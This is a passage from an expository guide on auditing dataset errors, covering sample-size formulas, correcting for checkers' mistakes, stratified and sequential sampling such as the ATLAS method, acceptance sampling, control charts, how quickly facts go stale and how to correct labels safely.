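The auditor has to guess the error rate p before starting, or estimate it from a small pilot sample. The most cautious guess is 50%, which requires 2,401 records for a margin of ±2 points. If the true rate is low, a margin of 2 points is too wide to be of much use, because an estimate of "1%, give or take 2" is compatible with no errors at all. It then makes more sense to set the margin as a fraction of the rate. An estimate within a fifth of the true rate takes 864 records if 10% are wrong, but about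 9,500 if 1% are.

These numbers apply to one overall rate. An auditor who wants ±2 points for each of 16 categories needs about 864 records from every category, or 13,800 in total.

Sample-size formulas also assume that the auditor draws each record separately. In hospital data it is easier to draw 50 patients and check 20 values for each than to draw 1,000 values separately, but errors tend to cluster by patient, since one careless coordinator may have entered everything for a patient. If ρ is the correlation between errors in the same patient's values and m is the number of values checked per patient, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.1 that factor is 2.9, so the 1,000 values provide only as much information as about 345 independent ones.

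### When a sample contains no errors

If the error rate is p, the chance that n random records are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim "below 0.5%" with 95% confidence, an auditor needs a sample so large that a dataset with 0.5% errors would pass at most one time in twenty:

$$0.995^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.995} = 597.6.$$

So 598 records are enough if none of them has an error. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. If none of n records is wrong, the error rate is probably below 3/n.

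Even good data often fails this test. If a dataset has an error rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 598 records has a 55% chance of containing no errors. A plan that tolerates one error needs about 950 records to support the same claim. The auditor has to choose the plan before starting, because adding records after an unlucky result gives the dataset a second chance to pass.

A small sample with no errors is weak evidence that the error rate is low. Finding no errors in 40 records is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to 7.2% (1 − 0.05^(1/40)), or 7.5% by the rule of three. Ding and Wu (2026) had to interpret such a result in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*. CyberGym tests whether AI agents can reproduce known security flaws. The agent gets the vulnerable version of a program and a description of the flaw, and has to write an input that crashes this version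 but not the repaired one.

Ding and Wu audited all 1,507 tasks and concluded that 338 (22.4%) have inconsistent materials. In 205 tasks, the repaired version still contains a flaw that matches the description, so an agent can follow the description and still fail because its input crashes both versions. In another 110, the description and the repair both concern a different flaw from the one in the task's crash report. Agents can also pass by triggering the wrong flaw. The model GLM-5.3 passed 85.3% of the tasks, but only 78.8% when the crash had to come from the intended flaw. An AI model made many of the judgements about whether it did, and nobody has independently validated them.

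An AI model also did most of the audit. It assessed every task twice, and experts settled the 107 cases where its two assessments differed. The model could have made the same mistake twice on the other 1,400 tasks, so people reviewed 90 of them without seeing its answers.

| Model's assessment | Tasks | Reviewed by people | Assessment wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency | 1,134 | 40 | 0 |
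| Repaired version still has a matching flaw | 149 | 25 | 2 |
| Description and repair concern another flaw | 98 | 18 | 0 |
| Only the description or only the repair is wrong | 19 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 1,400 | 90 | 2 |

Each row is a stratum, a group of records that the auditor samples separately. The unweighted rate is two mistakes in 90, or 2.2%, but this gives too much weight to the second row, where people reviewed 17% of the tasks, compared with 3.5% in the first. Weighting each stratum by its size gives (149/1,400) × (2/25) = 0.85%.

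That estimate depends heavily on the zero in the first row. If the model was wrong about 7.2% of those 1,134 tasks, it missed about 80 faulty ones, and the share of faulty tasks in CyberGym would be close to 28% instead of 22.4%. Ding and Wu therefore don't present 0.85% as an upper limit.

### Correcting for the checkers' own mistakes

The calculations so far assume that whoever checks a record always gets it right. When checkers make mistakes, the share of records they call wrong, q, differs from the true error rate, p. Let Se (sensitivity) be the share of wrong records that they recognise as wrong, which is their recall, and let Sp (specificity) be the share of correct records that they accept. They call a record wrong either because it is wrong and they notice, or because it is correct and they misjudge it:

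$$q = Se\,p + (1-Sp)(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose checkers mark 12% of a sample as wrong, with Se = 0.85 and Sp = 0.95. The true rate is then 0.07/0.80 = 8.75%. Of 1,000 records, about 88 are wrong. The checkers catch 74 of these, but they also mark 46 of the 912 correct records as wrong.

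Specificity matters most when errors are rare, because nearly all records are then correct. In this example, the true rate would be 11.0% if Sp were 0.97 and 2.7% if it were 0.90.

The correction also widens the confidence interval, because it divides the uncertainty in q by 0.80. To get within 2 points, the auditor needs about 1,580 checks, compared with 770 if the checkers never made mistakes. That still assumes the auditor knows Se and Sp exactly. The auditor can estimate them by mixing in records already known to be correct or wrong. If the checkers accept 190 of 200 correct records, Sp is about 0.95, but the uncertainty in that figure alone adds about 3.4 points on either side of the estimated error rate. Many audits would therefore gain more from testing their checkers than from checking more records.

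The test records also have to resemble the real ones. A checker who easily spots a resume labeled "invoice" may still accept a memo labeled "letter".

### Checking both flagged and unflagged records

In two-phase sampling, a program first flags suspicious records in the whole dataset, and people then check random samples of the flagged and unflagged records. The auditor weights the error rate in each sample by the size of the group it came from, as Northcutt and colleagues did for ImageNet.

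An audit that leaves out the second sample can miss most of the errors. On the tobacco documents, confident learning with LayoutLMv3 flagged 2.2% of the test pages, and 57% of those flagged had wrong labels. These account for only 0.022 × 0.57 = 1.3 points of the 11.8% error rate. The other 10.5 points come from the unflagged pages, about one in nine of which has a wrong label.

How should the auditor divide the checks between the two groups? The most efficient rule, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, makes the number of checks in stratum s proportional to

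$$N_s\sqrt{p_s(1-p_s)},$$

where Nₛ is the number of records in the stratum and pₛ its error rate. Large strata get more checks, and so do those where the outcome of a check is hard to predict. The table compares the LayoutLMv3 flags with those of an imaginary program that finds 90% of the errors.

| | LayoutLMv3 on the tobacco documents | Imaginary better program |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 11.8% | 10% |
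| Records flagged | 2.2% | 15% |
| Precision | 57% | 60% |
| Recall | 10.5% | 90% |
| Checks for ±2 points, simple random sample | 1,000 | 864 |
| Checks for ±2 points, two-phase sample | 950 | 262 |

The better program saves more than two thirds of the work, while the LayoutLMv3 flags save 5%. Precision is nearly the same in both columns, so the difference comes almost entirely from recall. In practice the auditor should check somewhat more than 262 records, because only 145 of them would be unflagged. Even if all 145 were correct, the error rate in that group could still be as high as 2% by the rule of three.

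### Why missed records are hard to sample

Many researchers check only flagged records, because there are few of them. The result can be misleading, because this check leaves out records that should have been flagged but weren't. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026), a small language model read 35,618 LinkedIn job postings and labelled each one as remote or not. It flagged 2,450 as remote, and about 95% of these flags were right according to the text of the posting. But employers had marked 4,787 postings as remote, and the model missed 2,637 of those, or 55%.

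The employers' own entries are not fully reliable either. When the model called a posting remote and the employer had not, the text supported the model 86% of the time. But Farahat's audit of the texts also suggests that the model undercounts remote jobs. The audit puts their share at 12.7%, even counting every posting that doesn't mention remote work as not remote. The model flagged 6.9%, so it missed about half.

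Auditors can find such misses only by reading the unflagged postings, and most of those postings aren't remote. A random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 misses. The largest stratum had 28,500 unflagged postings without any keyword for remote work. The auditors found no remote jobs there in the first rounds of reading, but the error rate could still have been as high as 3.3%. That would mean 940 hidden remote jobs, about a fifth as many as employers had marked in the whole dataset. Each posting the auditors had read stood for about 300 others, so finding a single remote job would have changed the estimate considerably. They eventually read 336 postings from this stratum and found no remote jobs, which lowered the upper limit on the error rate to 0.9%.

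Farahat recommends a pilot of 150 to 300 records from all strata, followed by a second round that uses Neyman's rule. If the pilot found no errors in a stratum, the rule would assign it no further checks, even though 20 error-free records from a stratum can't rule out an error rate of 15%. For these strata, the auditor should use the upper limit from the rule of three as the error rate instead of zero.

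The model was also more likely to miss remote jobs with longer postings. It missed 45% of those with the shortest postings and 63% of those with the longest, probably because a long posting may mention remote work only once. Longer postings tend to advertise better-paid jobs. With the model's labels, remote jobs seemed to pay about 9% more than comparable jobs, while the corrected figure is about 15%. About two thirds of this bias disappeared in a simulation where each group of similar jobs had the same number of misses, but chosen at random.

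Having the model label more postings would not have helped, because it would have kept missing the same kind of job. So the number of postings people must check depends on the precision they want and the quality of the labels, not on how many postings the model has labelled.

People who check records can introduce their own bias. When Farahat could see the salaries in job postings, the share he judged to be remote rose with pay about three times as steeply as when he couldn't. The comparison covered only 200 postings and the difference is uncertain, but hiding such information from checkers takes little effort.

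### Looking at the results too early

An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate when the auditor fixes the sample size in advance. That figure doesn't necessarily hold if the auditor looks at the results as they come in and stops once the estimate is good enough, as auditors naturally want to do. The chance that at least one interval misses the true rate is about 14% with five evenly spaced looks, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty, and it keeps rising as long as the auditor continues. If a dataset's owner stops at the first favourable interval, the result may be favourable only by chance.

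A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each check, with at most a 5% chance that any of them misses the true error rate. The auditor can therefore look at the results after every record and stop at any time.

One way to construct a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets against a particular error rate. The gambler starts with $1 and bets that the true rate is below 10%. Each correct record multiplies the money by 1.05, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.55. If the true rate is exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the game is fair. In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville proved that in a fair game of this kind, the chance of *ever* reaching $40 is at most 1 in 40. If the gambler does reach $40, the auditor can reject 10% as the true rate.

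With these stakes, the first gambler needs 76 correct records in a row to reach $40, and every wrong record cancels the gains from about 12 correct ones. A second gambler bets that the error rate is above 10%, also with a 1 in 40 chance of a false rejection, which brings the total risk to 5%. The software runs both bets for every possible error rate. The interval contains the rates for which neither gambler has yet reached $40.

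### ATLAS

Confidence sequences have often required too many checks to be practical. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, developed a method called ATLAS that reduces the number by predicting which labels are wrong and choosing the next record accordingly. To estimate an error rate, it works like this:

1. Divide the records into strata, usually by label. Other information, such as which camera took the picture, can divide them further.
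2. Predict the error rate in each stratum from the checks so far. Before the first check, the prediction is 50% everywhere.
3. Choose a stratum at random, with higher probabilities for those that Neyman's rule favours. To make sure that no stratum is neglected, 30% of the probability depends only on the number of unchecked records.
4. Have an expert check one random record from that stratum.
5. Combine the prediction and the result of the check into a new estimate of the overall error rate.
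6. Update the bets, and stop when the interval is narrow enough.

Step 5 has to compensate for the uneven sampling. Let θ̂ be the predicted error rate of the whole dataset, N its number of records, M the number of unchecked records in the chosen stratum, π the probability of choosing that stratum and ê its predicted error rate. With x = 1 if the expert finds the label wrong and x = 0 otherwise, the estimate is

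$$Z = \hat\theta + \frac{M}{N\pi}\,(x - \hat e).$$

Suppose a dataset has 8,000 records labeled "cattle", with a predicted error rate of 5%, and 2,000 labeled "lion", with a predicted error rate of 50%. The predicted error rate for the whole dataset is then 14%. Lions are 20% of the records but get 31.5% of the checks because their labels are less certain. If the expert checks a lion record and finds the label wrong, Z is 0.14 + (0.2/0.315) × 0.5 = 0.46. If the label is right, Z is 0.14 − (0.2/0.315) × 0.5 = −0.18.

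A single value of Z is a poor estimate, but the values are right on average even if the predictions are wrong. Suppose the true error rates are 10% for cattle and 40% for lions, which makes 16% overall. The average of Z is then 0.14 + 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.16. Wrong predictions do make the values of Z vary more, so the audit takes longer.

### How many checks ATLAS saved

Lin and colleagues tested ATLAS on 33,403 animal sightings from automatic cameras in Kenya. Experts had already corrected the labels, so the researchers could replay the audit 100 times with the records in different random orders and count how many checks each method would have needed to reach ±2 points at 95.5% confidence. They repeated the test on three public datasets: CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators, 30,908 of the relabelled ImageNet photographs, and about 300,000 words from news articles with labels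 for names of people, places and organisations.

| Typical number of checks for ±2 points | Kenya | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | News text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Valid whenever the auditor stops* | | | | |
| ATLAS | 603 | 790 | 1,394 | 281 |
| ATLAS with random choice of records | 814 | 980 | 1,539 | 293 |
| Earlier confidence sequence (2020) | 4,021 | 4,035 | 2,216 | 435 |
| *Valid only for a sample size fixed in advance* | | | | |
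| Serfling's bound (1974) | 4,154 | 4,332 | 4,112 | 4,670 |
| Ordinary interval | 1,481 | 1,434 | 748 | 119 |

In Kenya, ATLAS needed 603 checks, compared with 4,021 for the earlier method. Most of that saving comes from the bets and the predictions in step 5, since ATLAS needed only 814 checks even when it chose records at random. Choosing records selectively instead reduced the number of checks by a further 26% in Kenya, 19% on CIFAR-10, 9% on ImageNet and 4% on the news text.

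Serfling's bound is strict, but it requires more checks than necessary because it holds for any error rate. It requires over 4,000 even for the news text, where only 1.2% of the labels are wrong. For most auditors, the ordinary interval is a better comparison. It needed about half as many checks as ATLAS on ImageNet and fewer than half on the news text. However, it is an approximation that allows the auditor to look at the results only once, and the figures in the table assume that the auditor knows the true error rate in advance. For Kenya, the figure of 1,481 implies that about 18% of the labels were wrong.

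In 94 of the 100 replayed Kenyan audits, the interval contained the true rate after every one of 5,000 checks, about as many as expected at 95.5% confidence.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

The Kenyan data come from a programme for biodiversity credits, which companies buy to pay landowners for protecting nature. The payment depends partly on a diversity score. If pₛ is the share of sightings that belong to species s, the score is

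$$\exp\Big(-\sum_s p_s \ln p_s\Big).$$

The diversity score equals 1 if all the animals belong to one species and 10 if ten species are equally common. It was 8.16 with the original labels and 4.94 with the experts' labels, so the wrong labels inflated it by 65%, which nobody could have predicted from an error rate of 18%.

The size of the effect depends on which wrong labels the records have. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 sightings are cattle and 100 are zebras, which gives a score of 1.38. If 50 of the cattle are mislabeled as zebras, the score rises to 1.53, which is 10% too high. If the same 50 are instead mislabeled as ten rare species, five as each, the score rises to 1.88, which is 36% too high, although the error rate is still 5%.

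ATLAS can account for such differences. In the simplest case, the auditor replaces x in step 5 with a number between 0 and 1 for how much each kind of mistake matters. Mistaking cattle for a lion might count as 1, and confusing two similar antelopes as 0.1. The diversity score is harder, because the effect of a mistake depends on how common each species is. For the upper end of the interval, ATLAS gives each sighting of species s a weight of ln(1/p̂ₛ), where p̂ₛ is the predicted share of that species. A species that makes up half of the sightings gets a weight of 0.69 and one that makes up a thousandth gets 6.9, so ATLAS directs more checks to records that may involve a rare species. For the lower end, it has to rule out every mix of species that would have a lower score and still fit the checks so far.

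To estimate the score within 5%, ATLAS typically needed 1,625 checks, nearly three times as many as certifying the error rate took. A version that looked for uncertain labels but ignored their effect on the score needed 1,913, and checking records at random took 2,550. The two earlier methods didn't reach this precision within 10,000 checks.

Lin and colleagues also tried a method that relies on a statistical model of the mistakes and needed only 250 checks. Its interval contained the true score at the end of 96 of 100 audits. But it contained the true score at every look during the audit in only 71, so an auditor who stopped for some other reason would have had less protection against an interval that missed the true score.

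### When ATLAS does worse than random sampling

ATLAS saves few checks when all strata have similar error rates, because no record is much more informative than another. It can also increase the number of checks if its predictions are badly wrong. The initial estimate of the error rate hardly matters if it is moderate. The Kenyan audit took 603 to 631 checks with initial estimates between 20% and 80%. But when the software was set to treat every label as certainly correct at the start, the audit took 2,352 checks, more than with random selection.

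The researchers also reversed the predictions so that ATLAS checked first where labels were most certain. Reversing them for only the first 25 checks eliminated the advantage over random sampling. With the predictions reversed throughout, ATLAS typically needed 4,441 checks, compared with 1,775 for random sampling, and 35 of 100 audits didn't reach the target within 5,000. An auditor who has little idea where the errors are should therefore start with a random sample and use the predictions only for later checks.

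ATLAS also treats the experts' labels as the truth, but mistakes in those labels can matter more than the choice of records. If the true error rate in Kenya is 18%, and experts recognise 95% of wrong labels but also reject 5% of correct ones, the audit's estimate will approach about 21%. That is outside the promised margin of 2 points, and further checks by the same experts won't bring it closer to the true rate.

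## How often must a dataset be checked again?

An audit's result describes the dataset on the day of the audit, however many records the auditor checks. How long the result remains valid depends on whether people add records, change what the labels mean, or rely on statements that can stop being true.

### What can change after an audit

A yearly audit makes little sense for a frozen dataset, one whose records nobody adds to or edits. Its labels can become wrong only if someone redefines a category or puts the data to a new use. Until then, a second audit under the same rules just narrows the confidence interval. A new use can also make an old error matter. The reversed chest-pain codes, for example, lowered models' scores only once the models read the codes as words.

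Even a dataset that is supposed to be frozen may have changed, so it is worth checking. The Iris data, a standard set of flower measurements for testing algorithms, had been in use for years before anyone noticed that several versions were circulating. Longjohn and colleagues show that in one version the petal length of the 90th flower is 5 instead of 4. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, almost always changes when the file changes. Comparing checksums takes seconds, so users can do it at every download.

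Some frozen tests contain questions whose answers change. Jiang and colleagues report that nobody has systematically updated the tests they examined, although citations of those tests keep rising. Unless its answers include a date, such a test needs to be rechecked as the world changes, just as a retrieval corpus does.

New batches of data need their own checks as they arrive, because a check of the whole dataset can obscure a problem in the new records. Suppose a dataset has 24,000 labels, 2% of them wrong, and a new team adds 2,000 labels a month, 5% of them wrong. After a year the dataset has 480 + 1,200 = 1,680 wrong labels out of 48,000, or 3.5%. An auditor who sampled the whole dataset then would see a moderate rise in the error rate, but one who sampled the first new batch could see after the first month that the new team's error rate was more than twice the old one.

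A retrieval corpus can become less accurate even if nobody edits it, because its statements go out of date. How often it needs checking depends on how quickly this happens, which varies widely between kinds of statements.

### A simple model of error growth

As an illustration, suppose 2.0% of the statements in a corpus are wrong today and the error rate rises by 0.25 percentage points a month. The owner has set a tolerance limit of 3.5%, meaning that someone must act if the rate goes higher. After t months the error rate in percent is

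$$e(t) = 2.0 + 0.25\,t,$$

which reaches 3.5% after six months. With a yearly audit, the corpus can spend six months beyond the limit, and 5.0% of its statements are wrong by the time the auditor returns. Even a six-monthly audit is slightly too late, because corrections take time. If they take a month, the audit has to start by month five.

The audits also have to be large enough to detect the rise. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ (80% power) needs this many records in each of two audits:

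$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}.$$

Detecting a rise from 2.0% to 3.5% takes about 1,860 records per audit. If audits are done every three months instead, the rise between them is only 0.75 points, and detecting it takes about 6,470 records per audit. So an auditor who checks more often should compare each result with the first audit or look at the whole series, not just at the change since the previous one.

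Nobody knows the growth rate in advance, and two audits give only a rough estimate of it. With 1,860 records in each, the 95% confidence interval for a measured rise of 1.5 points runs from about 0.45 to 2.55 points. Over six months that is 0.08 to 0.43 points a month, so a corpus that starts at 2.0% could reach the limit in three and a half to twenty months. I would not trust a time between audits calculated this way until several audits support it.

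### Acceptance sampling for monthly batches

Manufacturers have long had rules for repeated inspection. In acceptance sampling, an inspector checks a random sample from each batch and accepts the batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of errors. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, a guide from the US standards agency, traces the usual tables to the US military in the Second World War. The tables became the international standard ISO 2859. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999) lists "data or records" among the things the rules apply to.

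Suppose annotators deliver 2,000 labels a month, and the buyer sets an acceptance quality limit of 1.5% wrong labels. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the plans for batches of this size. Under normal inspection, the buyer checks 125 labels and accepts the batch if at most five are wrong. Tightened inspection allows only three errors in 125. Reduced inspection requires just 50 checks and also allows three errors. The binomial formula gives the chance that a batch passes:

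| Labels wrong in the batch | Normal | Tightened | Reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 99% | 88% | 99% |
| 2.0% | 96% | 76% | 98% |
| 3.5% | 73% | 36% | 90% |
| 5.0% | 40% | 12% | 76% |

A single inspection gives the buyer little protection, since a batch with 3.5% errors usually passes. Most of the protection comes from the rules for switching between plans, which SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* lists:

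- The buyer starts with normal inspection and switches to tightened inspection if two of five or fewer consecutive batches fail.
- After five accepted batches in a row, the buyer returns to normal inspection.
- If five batches fail under tightened inspection, the buyer stops accepting batches on the basis of samples.
- Good results earn points, and at 30 points the buyer may switch to reduced inspection. One failed batch ends it.

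In this example, a batch earns three points if its sample contains at most three errors, which is the next stricter limit. Any other result resets the score to zero, so the annotators must meet that limit ten months in a row to qualify for reduced inspection.

If 5% of the new team's labels are wrong, there is a 91% chance that at least two of its first five batches fail, which triggers tightened inspection. Reaching five failures after that would take about six more months. This is slow because the rules are based on the number of batches rather than elapsed time. A buyer who divides the labels into weekly batches gets a faster reaction but has to check more labels in total.

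What happens to failed batches matters too. If the buyer checks every label in them and corrects the wrong ones, the average error rate in the data that enter the dataset is

$$\frac{P_a\,p\,(N-n)}{N},$$

where p is the error rate on delivery, Pₐ the chance of passing, N the batch size and n the sample size. Under normal inspection, this average never exceeds about 2.4%, however bad the deliveries are, because very bad batches nearly always fail and get a full check. The guarantee assumes that the checkers recognise every wrong label.

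Acceptance sampling can also save work if the buyer only needs to decide whether to accept the data. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, simulated it on two datasets with known errors, aiming to accept data with 1% errors and reject data with 3%. One dataset was a collection of news sentences, 6.4% of which had wrong labels. Checking one sentence at a time and stopping once the decision was clear took 92 checks on average, compared with 585 for a fixed sample and at least 803 for estimating the error rate to within one percentage point. The saving was smaller for film reviews with 2.0% errors, which took 462 checks instead of 682. The verdicts on the reviews were also inconclusive, because 2.0% lies between the two targets. The method also doesn't give the buyer a precise error rate to publish.

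ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the current edition, applies to a continuing series of batches from one producer using one process. If the annotators start using a new AI model to suggest labels, the good record of earlier batches is weak evidence about the next one, and the buyer should start a new series under normal inspection. A frozen dataset is a single batch, so the switching rules can't protect its users. The 1999 edition refers readers to a different set of plans for isolated batches.

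### Control charts

A control chart shows the error rate in each successive sample, with limits that the rate should rarely cross by chance. If p̄ is the usual error rate and n the number of records in each sample, the limits are

$$\bar p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}}.$$

The factor of three is the default in *Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)*, a software manual. Suppose an auditor checks 500 random records from the corpus every month and the usual error rate is 2.0%. The upper limit is 3.9%, so 20 or more errors are a signal. If the true rate stays at 2.0%, a false alarm occurs in about 0.3% of months.

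The chart is worse at detecting a slow rise in the error rate. When the rate reaches 3.5% in month six, the expected number of errors is 17.5, still below the limit, and the chance of a signal that month is about 30%. The chance of at least one signal over all six months is about 56%. Critical Manufacturing's *Fraction Defective (p)*, another software manual, accordingly recommends this chart for detecting large shifts.

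Adding up the monthly samples makes an increase in errors easier to detect. In month six alone, the auditor expects 7.5 more errors than usual, or 2.4 standard errors. Over all six months, the auditor expects about 86 errors instead of the usual 60, a difference of 3.4 standard errors. An auditor who checks the running total every month should use a confidence sequence or a similar method.

### How quickly facts go out of date

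In *Not All Memories Age the Same*, Karhade (2026) measured how long text lasts in 107 Wikipedia articles by comparing up to 50 versions of each.

| Part of the article | Share that editors replaced | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence | 92% | 43 days |
| Section text | 65% | 93 days |
| Infobox field | 37% | 3,650 days |
| Category | 0% | 7,358 days |

Editors also replace sentences to improve their style, so these durations are not the times after which half the facts become false. The figures evidently include text that was still in place at the end, since categories have a median of 20 years although editors never replaced any. Ten years is therefore a minimum for most infobox fields.

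Edits to a dataset are a poor measure of change in the world. In *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?*, Shrinivasan and Razniewski (2022) examined 200 changes to the entries for Premier League footballers in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Only 9% reflected a real event, such as a transfer to a new club. Another 62% were late additions of older facts, and 29% were corrections. The sample covered just four properties, with 50 changes to each, and the share reflecting real events ranged from 17% for a player's team to none for the country he plays for.

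This uncertainty greatly affects the timetable. If editors replace 37% of infobox fields in ten years at a steady rate, they replace 1.5% in about four months. But if only 9% of those replacements reflect a change in the world, as in the football sample, it takes more than three and a half years for 1.5% of the fields to go out of date. An auditor should read a sample of the edits before using the number of edits to set the interval between checks.

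Karhade also found that older text is less likely to change than newer text, in every group of Wikipedia facts that editors had revised. The model for the share of facts that remain unchanged after time t is

$$S(t) = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{t}{\tau}\right)^{\kappa}\right],$$

where τ sets the time scale. With κ = 1, a fact is equally likely to change in any month. The Wikipedia groups had values between 0.17 and 0.70, which means that the risk falls with age. Suppose κ is 0.5 and 10% of new entries change in their first month. Another 10% of the remaining entries then change by month 4, another 10% by month 9, and another 10% by month 16. Checks at 1, 4, 9 and 16 months would each find about the same share of changed entries, while a fixed interval would come too late for new entries and too often for old ones.

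The pattern may arise partly because each group mixes stable and unstable facts, and the unstable ones change first. The schedule works whether or not this explanation is right, but it doesn't work for facts with a fixed term, such as who is president. The longer a president has been in office, the sooner the entry will need to change.

Software can help choose which facts to check first. Shrinivasan and Razniewski trained a program to predict from a footballer's Wikipedia article whether his team had changed between 2017 and 2020. It had 81% precision and 85% recall on a test where half the players had changed teams. If only 10% of players had changed teams, precision would be about 32%, or three times as good as picking players at random. The number of past edits was almost useless for identifying which properties change in the world.

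Some developers skip the checks and make their search software rank older facts lower. In Karhade's test on simulated data, a search that ignored age scored 0.274 on a scale from 0 to 1 for putting current facts first. Applying the same age penalty to every fact reduced the score to 0.015, because it pushed down old facts that were still true. Penalties fitted to each kind of fact raised the score to 0.260, slightly below the search that ignored age.

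### Calendar checks and triggers

Public datasets often have no fixed interval between checks. Longjohn and colleagues recommend that repositories collect users' error reports in one place and assign a new version number whenever a file changes, but they don't say how often to repeat an audit. They also describe "living" datasets, whose makers keep adding examples and removing outdated ones, as with the rolling version of Humanity's Last Exam.

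Wikidata received 20 million edits in February 2021 alone, but volunteers often create an entry in one go and then leave it untouched for months or years. Systems that use a copy of Wikidata can be even more out of date. Shrinivasan and Razniewski report that one question-answering system still named Donald Trump as US president in March 2021, seven weeks after Joe Biden took office.

Wikidata grew from 20 million statements in 2015 to 1.2 billion in 2023, according to the survey *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023). That is an average of about 400,000 new statements a day, so rechecking every statement on a schedule is impractical. The survey describes a less laborious aid, in which a claim that a list is complete is stored with the latest date on which the claim held. A similar date on each record would show auditors which records have gone unchecked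 the longest.

Little evidence supports any particular interval. Klie and colleagues compare sample sizes, and the studies of Wikipedia and Wikidata measure change, but none of this work tests whether quarterly audits leave fewer errors than yearly ones. The yearly monitoring visits in the START trial found additional problems, but the trial didn't test any other interval.

Checks set off by events, or triggers, avoid some of this guesswork:

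| Event | What to check |
|---|---|
| New version of the dataset | Every changed record, and a sample of the unchanged ones |
| New definition of a category | Records in that category and in those people confuse with it |
| New use | The values and documentation that the new users will rely on |
| Unusual signal, such as a jump in complaints | The records concerned, and others from the same source |

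With a trigger, auditors can start on the right records much sooner than with a fixed schedule. If the owner of the tobacco documents redefined "memo", an auditor could start checking the letters and memos the same week and skip the invoices. Triggers also require little work while nothing happens, so they are the obvious choice for a frozen dataset.

But triggers only catch problems that someone has thought to look for. In the TEMPER study, monitors found serious problems at most of the sites that had set off few or no triggers. Disagreement between a model and the stored labels is a common signal, but it misses mistakes the model has learned. To estimate the error rate, Klie and colleagues therefore prefer random samples to ones chosen by error-detection software.

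An auditor who can check 500 records a month might therefore use 400 checks to respond to triggers and draw the other 100 records at random from the whole dataset. Suppose a fault that sets off no trigger affects 1% of the records. The random checks have a 63% chance of including at least one affected record in the first month and a 95% chance within three months. After a year, the auditor can also use the 1,200 random records to estimate the dataset's error rate, to within about 0.8 percentage points if the rate is 2%.

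The random part should also be unpredictable. The 2026 edition of the ISO standard lets buyers skip some batches from producers with a consistently good record, but requires them to choose the batches at random. If annotators knew the buyer checked only the first batch of each quarter, they could take more care with that one.

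## How are errors corrected without adding new ones?

Corrections can add errors, as the differently coded copies of the heart disease data show. The risk depends on the kind of correction, how reviewers choose the records, and who receives the result.

### Choosing the correction

| Problem | In training data | In test data |
|---|---|---|
| Another available label is correct | Replace the label | Replace the label |
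| Several labels are correct | Store all of them | Accept any of them |
| No available label is correct | Drop the record or add a category | Drop the record or add a category |
| Nobody can tell which label is correct | Lower the record's weight | Drop the record and report how many were dropped |
| The value is correct but the documentation is wrong | Correct the documentation | Correct the documentation |

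Replacing labels is often an imperfect process that introduces new errors, as *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) warns. The danger is greatest when most of the flagged records are correct. Suppose a reviewer fixes 90% of the wrong labels but also changes 10% of the correct ones. If 500 of 1,000 flagged labels are wrong, the review removes 450 errors and adds 50. If only 50 are wrong, it removes 45 and adds 95. In general, with precision P, a share r of wrong labels fixed and a share f of correct labels spoiled, relabelling reduces the number of errors only if

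$$P\,r > (1-P)\,f.$$

A second reviewer helps a lot. If a label changes only when two reviewers independently agree on the new one, the share of wrong labels that get corrected falls to 81%, but the share of correct labels that become wrong falls to about 1%. Reviewing the 1,000 mostly correct labels then removes about 40 errors and adds about 10.

Dropping a record takes less work than correcting it, because nobody has to find the right label. Li and colleagues report that the gains from the label-swap audit came from dropping records, and that the same procedure changed accuracy by at most 0.13 points on clean labels. The benefit is less certain when few labels are wrong. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) reports gains mainly under moderate or severe noise, and warns that aggressive filtering can discard correct but difficult records.

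Sometimes neither dropping nor relabelling records helps, because the problem is in the documentation. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) examined 870,514 apps labelled "removed" or "stable", which researchers use to predict which apps Google will take down. "Removed" means only that the app had disappeared by a second visit to the store, and some developers withdraw their own apps. Three detection programs all flagged the same 7,598 apps (0.9%). Neither dropping flagged apps nor flipping their labels improved the predictions, and dropping more apps made them worse. One reason is that the test apps have the same kind of labels, so a model that learns a better rule doesn't score higher. Renaming "removed" to "no longer in the store" would make all 870,514 labels correct, although someone would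 still have to find out why each missing app disappeared.

Dropping records also leaves less to learn from. In *Forget or Fine-tune?*, de Santana and Cordeiro (2026) replaced 30% or 60% of the CIFAR-10 training photographs with arbitrarily labelled pictures of other things. Models trained on everything reached 95.11% accuracy in both settings. Dropping the replacements and retraining lowered accuracy to 93.8% and 91.0%, respectively. The researchers conclude that the models still learned something useful from the replacements. That may be right, but the result needs repeating, because it is hard to explain why accuracy before dropping was identical when one setting had 35,000 genuine photographs and the other only 20,000.

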